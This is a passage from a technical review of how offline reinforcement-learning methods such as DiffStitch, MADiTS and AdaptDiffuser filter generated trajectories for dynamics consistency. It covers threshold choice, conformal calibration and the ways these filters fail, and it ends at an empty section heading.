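The backward check also has a weakness that a forward check avoids in deterministic tasks. In these tasks, a state and an action have only one outcome, but the same action can lead to the same outcome from several starting states. In the corridor, a robot that moves left ends up in cell 0 whether it started in cell 1 or was already in cell 0, against the wall. The starting cell can't be determined from the action and outcome, and if the backward model predicts a position between the two cells, both correct transitions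 will show a deviation. CABI may therefore discard accurate transitions wherever different states lead to the same place, such as at walls or joint limits.

CABI judges each transition separately, which is enough for learners such as TD3+BC and IQL. But removing a step from the middle of a DiffStitch trajectory would break the connection the trajectory was built to provide.

### AdaptDiffuser and the recomputed trajectory

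In *AdaptDiffuser*, Liang, Mu and colleagues (2023) used a similar check on trajectories from a diffusion model. Their planner, which is based on Diffuser, generates trajectories with reward guidance, filters them, and trains the diffusion model further on those that remain. Li and colleagues cite AdaptDiffuser when they introduce DiffStitch's forward check.

Since Diffuser's actions may not lead to the states beside them, AdaptDiffuser ignores the generated actions and works only from the states:

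1. An inverse model derives a new action from each pair of neighbouring states.
2. A transition function T computes where these actions would actually lead.
3. The filter drops the trajectory if the recomputed states differ too much from the generated ones.
4. A reward function scores the recomputed trajectory, and AdaptDiffuser keeps those with high enough rewards.

In the second step, AdaptDiffuser's formula starts each prediction from the previous recomputed state. DiffStitch's test instead starts each prediction from the generated state, so an error in one prediction doesn't carry over to the next.

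Suppose a robot can move at most 1 metre per step, but a generated trajectory has it moving 1.3 metres per step. The inverse model outputs a full-speed move at each step. DiffStitch measures a deviation of 0.3 metres at every step, however long the trajectory is. AdaptDiffuser measures a deviation of 0.3 metres after one step, 0.6 after two and 3 after ten.

With a threshold of 1 metre, DiffStitch would accept this trajectory at any length, and AdaptDiffuser would reject it at the fourth step. Chaining the predictions is thus better at catching small errors that are all in the same direction. But if T is a learned model, its own errors also build up, and a correct trajectory may fail simply because it is long.

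### Cutting at the first failure

Discarding a whole trajectory wastes the steps before the fault. MADiTS, the method Yuan, Bian and colleagues (2025) present in *Efficient Multi-Agent Offline Coordination via Diffusion-based Trajectory Stitching*, keeps those steps. It generates data for teams of agents that share a reward, such as simulated robots that must each reach a different landmark. Each agent has only a partial view of the environment, called its *observation*, so MADiTS generates sequences of the whole team's observations.

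In MADiTS, a diffusion model generates a continuation from a recorded starting point, guided towards a high return. An inverse model infers the team's actions, and a forward model predicts the next set of observations. MADiTS compares the predicted observations with the generated ones step by step. The first time they differ by more than a threshold, it removes the generated next observations and everything after them. It then generates and checks a new continuation, repeating this until the trajectory is complete or the number of failures reaches a limit.

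Yuan and colleagues call this check "bidirectional" because it uses both an inverse and a forward model, but it measures only the deviation between the generated and predicted next observations. CABI's check is also called bidirectional, but it runs the dynamics backwards in time.

After the dynamics check, MADiTS estimates how much each agent contributed to the reward. It then regenerates the movements of the agents that contributed least, while holding the others fixed. The result has to pass the dynamics check again, because the new movements may not fit with those of the rest of the team.

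Regenerating saves a lot of work on long trajectories, but it also gives bad continuations more chances to pass the filter. Suppose every continuation the generator produces from some state is impossible, and the forward model fails to reject 5% of them. If MADiTS makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The limit on failures therefore affects both how strict the filter is and how long generation takes.

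### Averaging the deviations

*MASTARS* (2026), another method for teams of agents, generates the agents' trajectories one at a time, conditioning each on those already generated. It accepts a set of trajectories if the deviation, averaged over all agents and time steps, is below a threshold ε. It measures deviation as a distance, whereas DiffStitch uses the squared distance.

To compare the rules, we can convert the earlier squared deviations of 0.3, 0.5 and 2.4 to distances of about 0.55, 0.71 and 1.55. A squared threshold of 2 corresponds to a distance of about 1.41.

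| Method | What it compares with the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DiffStitch | The largest deviation, 1.55 | Discards the whole trajectory |
| MADiTS | Each deviation in turn | Keeps two steps and regenerates the rest |
| MASTARS | The mean deviation, 0.94 | Keeps all three steps |

A single bad step raises the average deviation less in a long trajectory than in a short one, so it is easier to miss. If 99 steps each have a deviation of 0.5, the hundredth could have a deviation of 90 and the mean would still be below 1.4.

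Some leniency is practical in this case because the forward model in *MASTARS* predicts an agent's next observation from only that agent's own observation and action. In one of the benchmark tasks, the observation includes the relative positions of the other agents, which also depend on those agents' actions. The model doesn't receive those actions, so it can't predict the positions exactly, and even real transitions may deviate from its predictions. MADiTS avoids this problem by giving its forward model the whole team's observations and actions.

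The paper also measures how often generated transitions deviate from the true dynamics of these simulated tasks by more than ε. The rate is 2.0% for MASTARS, so some bad steps still pass the averaging filter. The rate is 19.0% for MADiTS, but this doesn't show that averaging works better than cutting, because the competing methods used different generators and had looser acceptance thresholds to keep enough data.

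### Ranking trajectories

A filter can also rank whole trajectories and keep a fixed number, much as CABI does with transitions. *BiTrajDiff* (2025) generates trajectories that extend forwards and backwards from a recorded state. It first keeps those with the lowest values of a score d, a step its pseudocode labels "ood", for out-of-distribution. It then keeps the ones with the highest returns from this smaller set.

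*Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a setting in which some of the data comes from an environment with different dynamics, such as a robot with a different body. It also filters by dynamics first, keeping trajectories with low "dynamics energy", a score that is lower when a trajectory matches the target environment more closely. It then ranks the trajectories it kept by predicted return.

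Selecting by predicted return after the dynamics check brings back the problem the check was meant to reduce. Suppose 200 trajectories pass the check and 5 of them, or 2.5%, contain a false shortcut. If the shortcuts give those 5 the highest predicted returns and the second stage keeps the top ten, they will make up half of the remaining data. AdaptDiffuser also selects by reward after its dynamics check, so it has the same risk.

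Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine the dynamics check with several others. Their system, LaMA-DT, fine-tunes a large language model to generate trajectories for many tasks, each described in words. The same language model then scores what it has generated. One of its six scores measures transition consistency:

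S₁ = the average over all steps of log p(sₜ₊₁ | task description, sₜ, aₜ)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the generated next state. Log p is higher when that state is more likely, so better trajectories have higher scores. If p were a normal distribution with a fixed spread, ranking by S₁ would be the same as ranking by mean squared deviation.

The other five scores measure how well the model can:

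- fill in a missing stretch of the trajectory
- continue it forwards from the start
- reconstruct it backwards from the end
- recover the task description from it
- produce it from the task description

LaMA-DT averages the six and keeps the K highest-scoring trajectories for each task.

High scores on the other tests can therefore make up for poor dynamics, because the filter sets no minimum score for the dynamics alone. Suppose trajectory A scores −1 on all six tests, while trajectory B scores −4 on transition consistency and −0.3 on the other five. B's average is about −0.92, which beats A's −1. In practice, though, the scores are related, because an impossible step will often score low on the other tests too.

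Using one language model for everything makes LaMA-DT's check less independent. LaMA-DT trains a small set of extra weights for each of the six skills, but the weights that generate the trajectories also produce the forward-continuation score. The model assigns high probability to the errors it tends to make, so this score will often be high for those errors.

Even so, the selection seems to improve the data. In a simulated running task, Zhao and colleagues found that filtering reduced the mean squared error of the generated dynamics from 0.0089 to 0.0031. They report the effect of all six scores together, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from transition consistency.

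MOREC (Luo et al., 2024) replaces the distance with a *dynamics reward*, a learned function that scores how well a transition fits the environment's dynamics, and uses this score to filter individual transitions. What counts as a bad transition therefore depends on training, whereas the distance in DiffStitch weights every component of the state equally.

### Checks that use the real dynamics

The most reliable check would compare each generated step with what really happens. A simulator can provide this, but an offline learner isn't supposed to have one, so it matters what the transition function T in AdaptDiffuser was.

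Liang and colleagues define T as the environment's own transition function and never describe training a model for it. Their appendix gives exact reward cut-offs for each dataset, but no value for the largest acceptable deviation.

In the first round on the HalfCheetah medium-expert dataset, the filter keeps only trajectories with a return of at least 10,840. The D4RL expert earns about 12,135 over a full episode of 1,000 steps, or roughly 390 per 32 steps, and AdaptDiffuser plans only 32 steps at a time. A trajectory with a return of 10,840 must therefore join many plans together, which requires some way to move the robot from one plan to the next. According to the appendix, the rewards were calculated with D4RL's locomotion suite.

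All this suggests that the locomotion trajectories came from the simulator, although the paper doesn't state it outright. If so, the check had no model error, and AdaptDiffuser's results are little evidence of how well a learned checking model would work. The deviation test may also have had little effect in these tasks. Liang and colleagues report that the recomputed states were very close to the generated ones, so they computed rewards directly from the generated states.

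*Towards Unified Expressive Policy Optimization for Robust Robot Learning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more explicit rule. Its system learns offline first and later continues with real interaction. During the offline phase, a diffusion policy generates a sequence of actions, and the algorithm samples each next state from what the paper calls the "real transition dynamics". The algorithm keeps the trajectory if the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the real dynamics and a learned model is below 0.05. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

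This can't work as an offline method, because sampling the real dynamics means running the robot or its simulator. It would also take a great deal of sampling, because Huang and colleagues want the generated dataset to be two to three times the size of the original, or at least two million steps for a D4RL medium dataset.

The comparison also has a technical problem. D4RL's locomotion simulators are deterministic, so each state-action pair leads to exactly one next state. The divergence between a single outcome and a continuous prediction, such as a normal distribution, is infinite, so no trajectory would pass if the model made predictions of that kind. The notation may be loose, and the "real" dynamics in the experiments may have been a second learned model. In that case the method compares two learned models, like most of the other filters here.

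If the algorithm uses the real dynamics, the filter removes the wrong data. Every sampled trajectory is already correct, since each of its steps really happened. Huang and colleagues train the dynamics model further on the accepted trajectories, but the filter accepts only those the model already predicts accurately and discards the ones that would have corrected the model's mistakes.

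## How is the threshold chosen?

A stricter threshold rejects more false steps but also more true ones. The papers on DiffStitch and MADiTS compare several thresholds by training a policy with each and running the policies in a simulator. Held-out recorded data can help choose a threshold without a simulator, because it shows how far true steps usually deviate from the dynamics model's predictions.

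### Strict and loose thresholds

A correct step can have a large deviation because the checking model also makes errors. Suppose again that one robot moved between cells 0 and 1 while another walked from cell 3 to the dock. A bridge between their trajectories includes a move right from cell 2 to cell 3, which neither robot made. If the checking model predicts that this move ends at 3.4, the squared deviation is 0.16, and a threshold of 0.1 rejects the step even though it is correct. A threshold of 2 accepts it, but also accepts the impossible jump from cell 1 to cell 3, whose squared deviation is 1. Any threshold between 0.16 and 1 would accept the correct step and reject the jump.

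On a larger task there may be no such value. Suppose the model's predictions are off by 0.1 near the recorded data and by 1 in the gaps between trajectories. To accept true steps in the gaps, the threshold has to be at least 1. Near the data, the filter will then accept any step that misses the true next state by up to 0.9. A stricter threshold removes those false steps, but also the true steps in the gaps. The remaining steps mostly resemble the recorded trajectories, so they add little for a learner.

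### DiffStitch's sweep

Li and colleagues used thresholds from 1 to 16, depending on the dataset. They tested four values on HalfCheetah medium-expert and trained three learners with each. The table gives normalised scores and their spreads, with the scores for recorded data alone in the last row.

| Threshold δ | TD3+BC | IQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8 ± 2.0 | 92.0 ± 1.7 | 93.1 ± 0.2 |
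| 2 | 96.0 ± 0.5 | 94.4 ± 1.4 | 92.6 ± 0.1 |
| 3 | 91.7 ± 3.2 | 95.0 ± 0.5 | 92.7 ± 0.6 |
| 4 | 94.4 ± 0.8 | 91.1 ± 2.7 | 92.6 ± 1.0 |
| No added data | 94.3 ± 0.9 | 92.7 ± 2.5 | 90.8 ± 1.4 |

They conclude that all three learners score lower when the threshold is too small or too large. Only IQL's scores clearly follow that pattern, rising to a peak at 3 and then falling. TD3+BC did best at 2, but it scored 2.7 points higher at 4 than at 3. Decision Transformer did best at 1, the strictest value tested, and its four scores are within half a point of each other. The published table highlights 92.7 as Decision Transformer's best score although 93.1 is higher, which may be why they included that learner in their conclusion.

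Most of the gaps are also about the size of the spreads. The largest is 4.3 points, between TD3+BC's scores at 2 and 3, which have spreads of 0.5 and 3.2. Whether chance could explain this gap depends on the number of training runs, which the paper gives as three in one place and ten in another for its main results. With three runs, the standard error of the gap is about 1.9 points, so chance could plausibly explain it, especially since it is the largest of many gaps. With ten runs, it is about 1.0, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

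The choice of threshold affects whether the added data appears to help. The paper's main results for this dataset use δ = 2, where TD3+BC scored 1.7 points higher than with recorded data alone. At δ = 3, it scored 2.6 points lower than with recorded data alone. IQL improved at δ = 2 and 3 but got worse at 1 and 4, while Decision Transformer improved at every threshold.

HalfCheetah medium-expert is also a poor dataset for detecting large effects, since all three learners already scored above 90 without added data. The sweep stops at 4, a quarter of the largest threshold Li and colleagues used elsewhere. The results include only scores, so they don't show whether δ = 1 rejected most of the bridges or hardly any.

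### MADiTS's sweep

Yuan and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.003, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 on Cooperative Navigation, a task in which each agent must reach a different landmark without hitting the others. They trained behaviour cloning policies on the resulting datasets, with five random seeds per threshold, and 0.01 gave the highest average return. They explain that a loose threshold fails to remove poor trajectories, while a very small one makes completing a trajectory take too long.

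The delay comes from regenerating every stretch that fails. In this task, MADiTS abandons a trajectory after three failures in a row or five in total. If each step passes 98% of the time, completing a 25-step trajectory would involve about 0.5 failures. At 80%, it would involve about 6, so MADiTS would abandon most attempts.

When Yuan and colleagues raised the limit on consecutive failures from one to five, the return first rose and then fell, so this limit needs tuning along with the threshold.

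### Why a good value for one task fails on another

Yuan and colleagues chose thresholds for MADiTS that differ by up to a factor of 500 across their ten tasks. They used 0.01 for Cooperative Navigation, 0.2 for StarCraft battles with two or three agents, 2 for a simulated ant controlled by four agents, and 5 for larger StarCraft battles. MADiTS uses the plain distance and DiffStitch uses the squared distance, so a threshold of 5 in MADiTS is equivalent to 25 in DiffStitch, and 0.01 is equivalent to 0.0001.

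Part of the variation comes from the number of components in a state, because the squared distance adds up the errors in all of them. A HalfCheetah state has 17 components, so δ = 2 allows an error of √(2/17), or about 0.34, in each. The same error per component would give a threshold of about 1.3 for Hopper, which has 11 components, and about 5.3 for the pen task, which has 45. These two values differ by a factor of four, whereas DiffStitch's thresholds differ by a factor of sixteen, so the number of components can't account for the whole range.

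The right threshold also depends on the units of the state. Recording a position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its squared error by 10,000. A HalfCheetah state mixes joint angles with speeds, so the same numerical error can be large in one dimension and small in another. An error of 0.34 radians in a joint angle, about 20 degrees, is large for one step, but an error of 0.34 radians per second is small for a joint that swings at several radians per second.

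Researchers often *normalise* states to avoid this, subtracting each component's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The DiffStitch paper doesn't specify whether the filter compares normalised states. If it does, δ = 2 is fairly strict, because two unrelated normalised states with 17 components have an average squared distance of 34. A threshold of 2 is about 6% of that, and a threshold of 16 is nearly half. If the states are in raw units, this comparison doesn't apply, so it is worth checking the preprocessing in Li and colleagues' public code before reusing a threshold.

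DiffStitch's rule rejects long bridges more often than short ones, so the right threshold also depends on trajectory length. If steps pass independently, a filter that accepts 90% of true 10-step trajectories can reject about one true step in 95. For 40-step trajectories, it can reject only about one in 380. A threshold tuned on short bridges will therefore tend to be too strict for long ones.

Scores that cover a whole trajectory also need a correction for length when trajectories vary in length, because a sum would favour short ones. *BiTrajDiff* can simply add up the novelty scores of the generated states because all its trajectories have the same length. In LaMA-DT, Zhao and colleagues divide each trajectory's score by the trajectory's length.

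### Calibrating on recorded trajectories

One way to choose δ is to keep some recorded transitions out of the model's training data, measure their deviations, and set δ so that most of them pass. A threshold set this way adjusts to the units, the number of components and the accuracy of the checking model. According to *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025), researchers have often chosen similar thresholds by rules of thumb or tuned them like any other setting.

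*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns this procedure into a guarantee. Suppose the filter should reject a true step with a probability of at most α, and there are n held-out deviations. The threshold is then the kth smallest of them, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 99 held-out deviations and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest. The guarantee requires the held-out and new deviations to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new deviation is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it exceeds the 95th smallest held-out value at most 5% of the time.

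*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) applies the method to unsafe robot actions. It explains that scores are exchangeable if all the examples come independently from one distribution and the scoring rule is fixed beforehand, and that the guarantee is an average over all the held-out sets that could have been drawn. A threshold set from 99 deviations would typically accept between 93% and 97% of true steps. With 999, the range narrows to about 94.3% to 95.7%.

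Steps from the same trajectory violate the exchangeability condition because they depend on one another. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions* therefore treats each complete trajectory as one example. For DiffStitch's rule, a researcher could record the largest deviation in one 40-step stretch from each of 99 held-out trajectories. Setting δ to the 90th smallest of these values would let at least 90% of new real 40-step stretches pass. This also accounts for length, because longer stretches tend to have larger maximum deviations.

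The filter can still apply the resulting threshold one step at a time, because a trajectory's largest deviation is below δ only if every deviation is. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses a trajectory-level threshold in this way to detect out-of-distribution states while a robot is running.

When each trajectory counts as a single example, a rejection rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 held-out trajectories. That is a small share of the about 1,000 trajectories in HalfCheetah medium, but pen-human has only 25, so holding out 19 would leave 6 for training the checking model.

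### What calibration achieved in a safety filter

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used a calibrated threshold with good results in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their filter overrides a robot's actions when a world model's predictions become too uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately on the same data. The calibration allows a small share of each trajectory's steps to exceed the threshold, so a single noisy value doesn't determine the result.

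In one test, a simulated car had to stay out of a region that never appeared in its 1,000 training trajectories. Seo and colleagues knew the true dynamics, so they could work out which states were really safe. They then moved the threshold up and down by 0.3:

| Threshold | Safe states classed as safe | Unsafe states classed as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated − 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
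| Calibrated + 0.3 | 98% | 43% |

Loosening the threshold did much more harm than tightening it by the same amount. The test uses a different kind of score and a far simpler system than HalfCheetah, so the size of the effect won't carry over to DiffStitch. But the test shows that a threshold set only from ordinary trajectories can be close to the point where performance drops sharply, and a researcher with no unsafe examples would have no way to predict the drop.

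### True steps in the gaps and false steps anywhere

Conformal calibration limits how often the filter rejects true steps that resemble the recorded ones. A bridge crosses a region with little data, where the checking model is less accurate, so the filter may reject true steps there much more often than the chosen 5%. A calibrated threshold is therefore likely to be too strict for a method meant to fill gaps in the data.

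The guarantee also doesn't limit how many false steps pass. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model's prediction can be wrong even when their test classifies a transition as in-distribution. To limit false acceptances, calibration needs examples known to be bad. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* calibrates on held-out unsafe actions for this reason. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025), which deals with synthetic data in general, uses a held-out set of generated examples that have both a quality score that is easy to obtain and a reliable one. It sets the cut-off on the easier score to keep the number of bad examples accepted within a limit, with a chosen probability.

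A reliable score for generated trajectories would come from checking them against the real dynamics. If a researcher can do this in a simulator, 59 randomly chosen accepted trajectories must all pass to give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted trajectories are false. Checking is even harder on a physical robot, because someone has to put the robot into each generated state before testing the next step.

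*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) addresses a similar problem, selecting safe trajectories from recorded data. It uses trajectories with safety labels to test a sequence of thresholds, stops at the first one that fails, and returns the last one that passed. If the first threshold fails, it returns a fallback marked as uncertified. A consistency filter could use the same procedure if labeled examples of true and false trajectories were available. Recorded transitions with swapped actions could serve as false examples, but the generator's mistakes may be much subtler.

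### Scaling by predicted variance and ranking

A single threshold treats an error of 0.5 the same way wherever it occurs. If the checking model also predicts its own variance, the filter can divide each squared error by that variance. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) uses errors scaled this way to judge dynamics models, though not to filter trajectories.

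Scaling the errors removes their units. If the model's predictions follow a normal distribution with the correct variance for each component, the sum of the scaled squared errors for a 17-component state averages 17 and stays below 27.6 for 95% of true steps. For the 45 components of the pen task, these numbers are 45 and 61.7. A researcher can then read the threshold from a statistical table without running a sweep.

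A model may predict a high variance where it has little data, which makes the filter more lenient in the regions where false steps are most likely. If the predicted standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 1, for example, an error of 2 counts the same as an error of 0.2 did before. A separate limit on ensemble disagreement would help, because it rejects steps for which the models have too little data.

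The predicted uncertainty also has to be accurate. Fellows and colleagues compare a model's average squared error with the variance across its ensemble and treat an error much larger than the variance as a sign of overconfidence. This check uses only recorded data, so it can't confirm that the uncertainty is accurate where there is no data.

Keeping a fixed number of the best trajectories avoids setting a threshold in particular units, since only the order matters, but the number still has to be chosen. If only 50 of 1,000 generated trajectories are true, keeping the best 100 admits at least 50 false ones, however good the ranking is.

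### Tuning without the environment

Both published sweeps use the real returns of trained policies to compare thresholds. A hospital or factory that turned to offline learning to avoid trial and error can't do this, because it would have to deploy another policy for every value tested. Tuning in the simulator is still common, and Fellows and colleagues point out that the interactions it requires are undocumented. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who measured how each algorithm's performance changes with the number of online evaluations allowed.

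Offline policy selection tries to rank the policies using only recorded data. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), on controlling how long buses wait at stops, follows a procedure from Paine and colleagues (2020). The procedure is to train policies with different settings, score each without running it, and test only the highest-ranked ones in the real environment. The score is the average Q-value that the learner's own network predicts at the end of training.

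That score would be a poor guide to δ. A loose threshold lets in false shortcuts, like the corridor's step from cell 0 to the dock, and these raise the predicted Q-values, so choosing δ by this score would favor the looser filter. An evaluator trained only on recorded transitions avoids this bias, but it can still overestimate the value of actions that the data doesn't cover. Fellows and colleagues note that Paine and colleagues' evaluator substantially overestimated returns in several domains and itself needed online tuning.

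TOReL trains an ensemble of dynamics models on the recorded data, tunes them to reduce their error and uncertainty, and then selects the learner's settings that give the highest predicted value. To choose the threshold δ this way, a researcher would train a policy for each candidate threshold, run each policy in the learned models, and compare the median returns.

In Fellows and colleagues' experiments, TOReL matched or beat selection by off-policy evaluation and was competitive with a method that tunes by interacting with the real environment. They tuned the settings of learning algorithms, so TOReL's accuracy in choosing filter thresholds remains untested. The models used for evaluation might also share the checking model's errors. A false shortcut that passed the filter would then raise the predicted return in the evaluation as well.

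A small amount of real interaction can help choose between settings when the predictions can't. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with several policies trained offline under different settings and a fixed budget of real steps. The budget covers both comparing the policies and training the chosen one further, so more comparison leaves fewer steps for training.

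Detecting differences as small as those in DiffStitch's sweep would use up a lot of that budget. Suppose two HalfCheetah policies differ by 2 points, and each policy's score has a standard deviation of 5 across episodes. Running each policy for 50 episodes gives a standard error of 1 point for the difference. That takes 100,000 real steps, as many as the smallest medium-replay datasets contain.

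## Which errors pass the filter?

The filter accepts a generated step if its next state is within δ of the dynamics model's prediction. Where that prediction is wrong, an accepted state can be much further than δ from the one the real environment would produce. Errors in other parts of the step, such as the reward, also pass because the filter compares only next states.

### What acceptance guarantees

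Take one generated step, and let s* be the state that the real dynamics would produce from the same state and action. The step's *true error* is the distance between s* and the generated next state s′. Let e be the distance between s* and the checking model's prediction. By the triangle inequality, a detour through the prediction can't be shorter than the direct route, so the true error of an accepted step satisfies

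‖s′ − s*‖ ≤ √δ + e

With δ = 2, √δ is about 1.41, so the true error is at most 1.51 where e is 0.1 and 6.41 where e is 5. If DiffStitch compares normalised HalfCheetah states, two unrelated states are typically about 5.8 apart, so a limit of 6.41 rules out very little.

The same inequality gives a lower limit on the error of a state that passes. If the prediction is 5 away from the truth, any state within 1.41 of the prediction is at least 3.59 from the truth. A correct step would deviate from the prediction by 5 and fail.

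| Checking model's error e | Does a correct step pass? | True error of accepted steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | 0 to 1.51 |
| 1 | Yes | 0 to 2.41 |
| 5 | No | 3.59 to 6.41 |

So wherever e is larger than √δ, the filter rejects every correct step, and everything it accepts is false.

How much the filter accepts there depends on the direction of the errors. If the generator's error g is perpendicular to the checking model's error e, the squared deviation is g² + e², which is at least 25 when e = 5, and the step fails. To pass, the generated state has to differ from the true state in nearly the same direction as the prediction does, and by a similar distance. In a state with 17 components, two unrelated errors are usually close to perpendicular. The filter therefore tends to remove large errors that only the generator makes and to keep errors that the generator shares with the checking model.

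A researcher can measure e on held-out recorded steps, but not in the gaps that a bridge crosses, where e is probably largest. The deviation doesn't measure how much data lies nearby, so a step far from every record passes if the two models extrapolate the same way. Li and colleagues therefore overstate what the threshold does when they say it guarantees that generated transitions stay in-distribution. Even small errors can matter, since the theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* implies that almost any imperfect model ranks some pair of policies wrongly.

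### A path through a wall

Suppose a wall divides a room into west and east sides. The data come from two robots, one on each side, that never touch the wall. The state is the robot's position, and the action is a displacement of up to 1 metre. In every record, the next position is the old position plus the displacement, and all the models learn this rule.

DiffStitch builds a bridge from west to east, straight through the wall, in steps of 0.8 metres. The inverse model infers a displacement of 0.8 metres for each step, and the checking model adds it to the previous position and gets exactly the generated state. The deviation is zero at every step, so no positive threshold rejects the bridge. The path is also shorter than any real route, so a learner will tend to favour it.

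This happens because the test uses an inverse model to infer an action from two states, then a forward model to predict the second state from the first state and that action. If both models have learned the same wrong rule, their errors cancel. A few recorded collisions could make the models disagree by giving the forward model examples of a robot that pushes against the wall and stays put.

Generators can produce paths that run into walls. When Liang and colleagues added a gold coin to a maze as an extra reward, Diffuser's new path to the coin hit a wall. AdaptDiffuser found a path that avoided it, but this is a single illustrated case, and AdaptDiffuser may have had access to the real dynamics.

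Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem when a stitching method chooses its destination. A state behind a wall can be close in a straight line but unreachable in the number of steps allowed. Their method, *ASTRO*, instead picks destinations using a learned estimate of the number of steps between states. That should help when the records include a route around the wall. In the divided room, no robot ever crossed between the two sides, so this estimate would also be a guess.

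### Adding more checking models

An ensemble of checking models can catch some errors if the filter rejects any step on which their predictions differ, but it can miss errors that all the models share. Networks that start from different random weights often extrapolate differently, so disagreement can reveal a lack of data. In the divided room, though, every model could learn the same rule of free movement, and they would all agree on the path through the wall.

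Partly shared errors weaken the signal too. Suppose each member's error has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The typical spread between members is then σ√(1 − ρ). This is as large as the typical error when the errors are independent, about half as large when ρ = 0.77, and zero when ρ = 1.

The value of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It is the mean correlation between the models' errors, and the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The models tended to make similar errors even though different companies trained them. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) finds a similar effect in infectious disease forecasting. Combining the models reduced the error by 34% relative to a baseline and barely beat the best single model, whereas independent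 and unbiased errors would have allowed a reduction of 97%. Neither paper studies dynamics models, but both suggest that training models separately doesn't make their errors independent.

The most direct recent test on dynamics models, reported in *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026), gave even less encouraging results. Khan and Šiljak trained three models to predict what happens when a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The models predict features extracted from camera images, and a separate network converts those features into positions, so error is measured in pixels. When the floor became slippery partway through a run, error rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but disagreement among the models fell to 0.77 times. An alarm based on disagreement, which normally goes off in 5% of runs, went off in only 2%. A change in lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement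 by 13%.

To find the cause, Khan and Šiljak removed all evidence of motion from the earlier frames in the models' input. The one-step error changed by at most a few per cent, even on the slippery floor. The models had evidently learned to ignore how the block was moving, because on the normal floor it moves only while the robot pushes it. None of them had any information about the floor that could make their predictions differ. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble wouldn't fix this.

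A slippery floor changes the dynamics, whereas a consistency filter usually deals with fixed dynamics that the data covers badly. Another of their tests is closer to the filter's situation. When the robot took actions unlike those in the training data, the error was 2.6 times as large by the tenth step, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large, far too small an increase to reflect the error. The ensemble was small and only briefly trained, and Khan and Šiljak don't claim that methods such as MOPO, which use compact states instead of images, fail in the same way.

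Results on compact states are better. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which examines a learned model of a robot, disagreement still tracked error among predictions with the same number of steps. The weakest correlation across five such checks was 0.58. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement ranks errors well near the training data and poorly away from it. For one set of image-based models, Khan and Šiljak give Vakalis's rank correlations as 0.678 under actions from a trained policy and 0.027 under random ones.

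An ensemble is therefore a sensible addition to the filter for the D4RL robots, whose states are lists of joint angles and speeds, but it will help least in the gaps where bridges most need checking. These experiments all concern errors in the ensemble's own predictions. Li and colleagues used a single checking model, so their results don't show how many false bridges an ensemble would have removed.

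Training the checking model separately from the generator, as DiffStitch does, gives only limited protection. Their random training errors probably differ, but both models learn from the same dataset, so they can share errors where it lacks examples. A more independent check needs information from outside that dataset. For instance, D4RL's HalfCheetah datasets all come from the same simulated robot, so a checking model trained on several of them could catch errors made by a generator trained on one, though the extra data would also be useful for training the policy. An engineer can also write down known constraints, such as the position of a wall or the limits of a joint, and reject any step that breaks them.

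### When one action has two possible outcomes

The filter can also fail where there is plenty of data. Suppose a puck hits a post at position 0 and bounces to +1 or −1 with equal chance. It never stops at 0. A forward model trained with squared error looks for the prediction p with the smallest average error:

½(1 − p)² + ½(−1 − p)² = 1 + p²

The minimum is at p = 0, so the model predicts the one position the puck can't occupy. Both real outcomes have a squared deviation of 1, and DiffStitch's rule rejects them whenever δ is 1 or less. An impossible trajectory in which the puck stops inside the post has a deviation of 0 and passes. No threshold accepts the real outcomes and rejects the impossible one, because any δ above 1 accepts all three.

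Whether a probabilistic model, which predicts a distribution over next states, avoids this error depends on the type of distribution. According to *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), the standard probabilistic ensemble represents randomness with a normal distribution. Fitted to the puck, that distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its density is about 0.40 at the impossible position and 0.24 at each real one, so a filter that rejects improbable steps would still reject the real outcomes before the impossible one.

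A model with two narrow peaks would handle this case correctly. If each peak has a standard deviation of 0.1, the density is about 2 at +1 and −1 and nearly zero at 0. A diffusion model can also learn several outcomes, so a filter could draw five predictions from it and compare the generated state with the nearest one. The chance that all five land on the wrong side is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

The main benchmarks can't test this remedy, because D4RL's locomotion simulators are deterministic. Khan and Šiljak also used a deterministic simulator. The problem can still arise in deterministic systems when the recorded state leaves something out. If the data doesn't record whether a floor is wet, the same action in the same recorded state will sometimes make a robot slip and sometimes not, and the model will predict an outcome partway between the two.

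### How many accepted segments are bad

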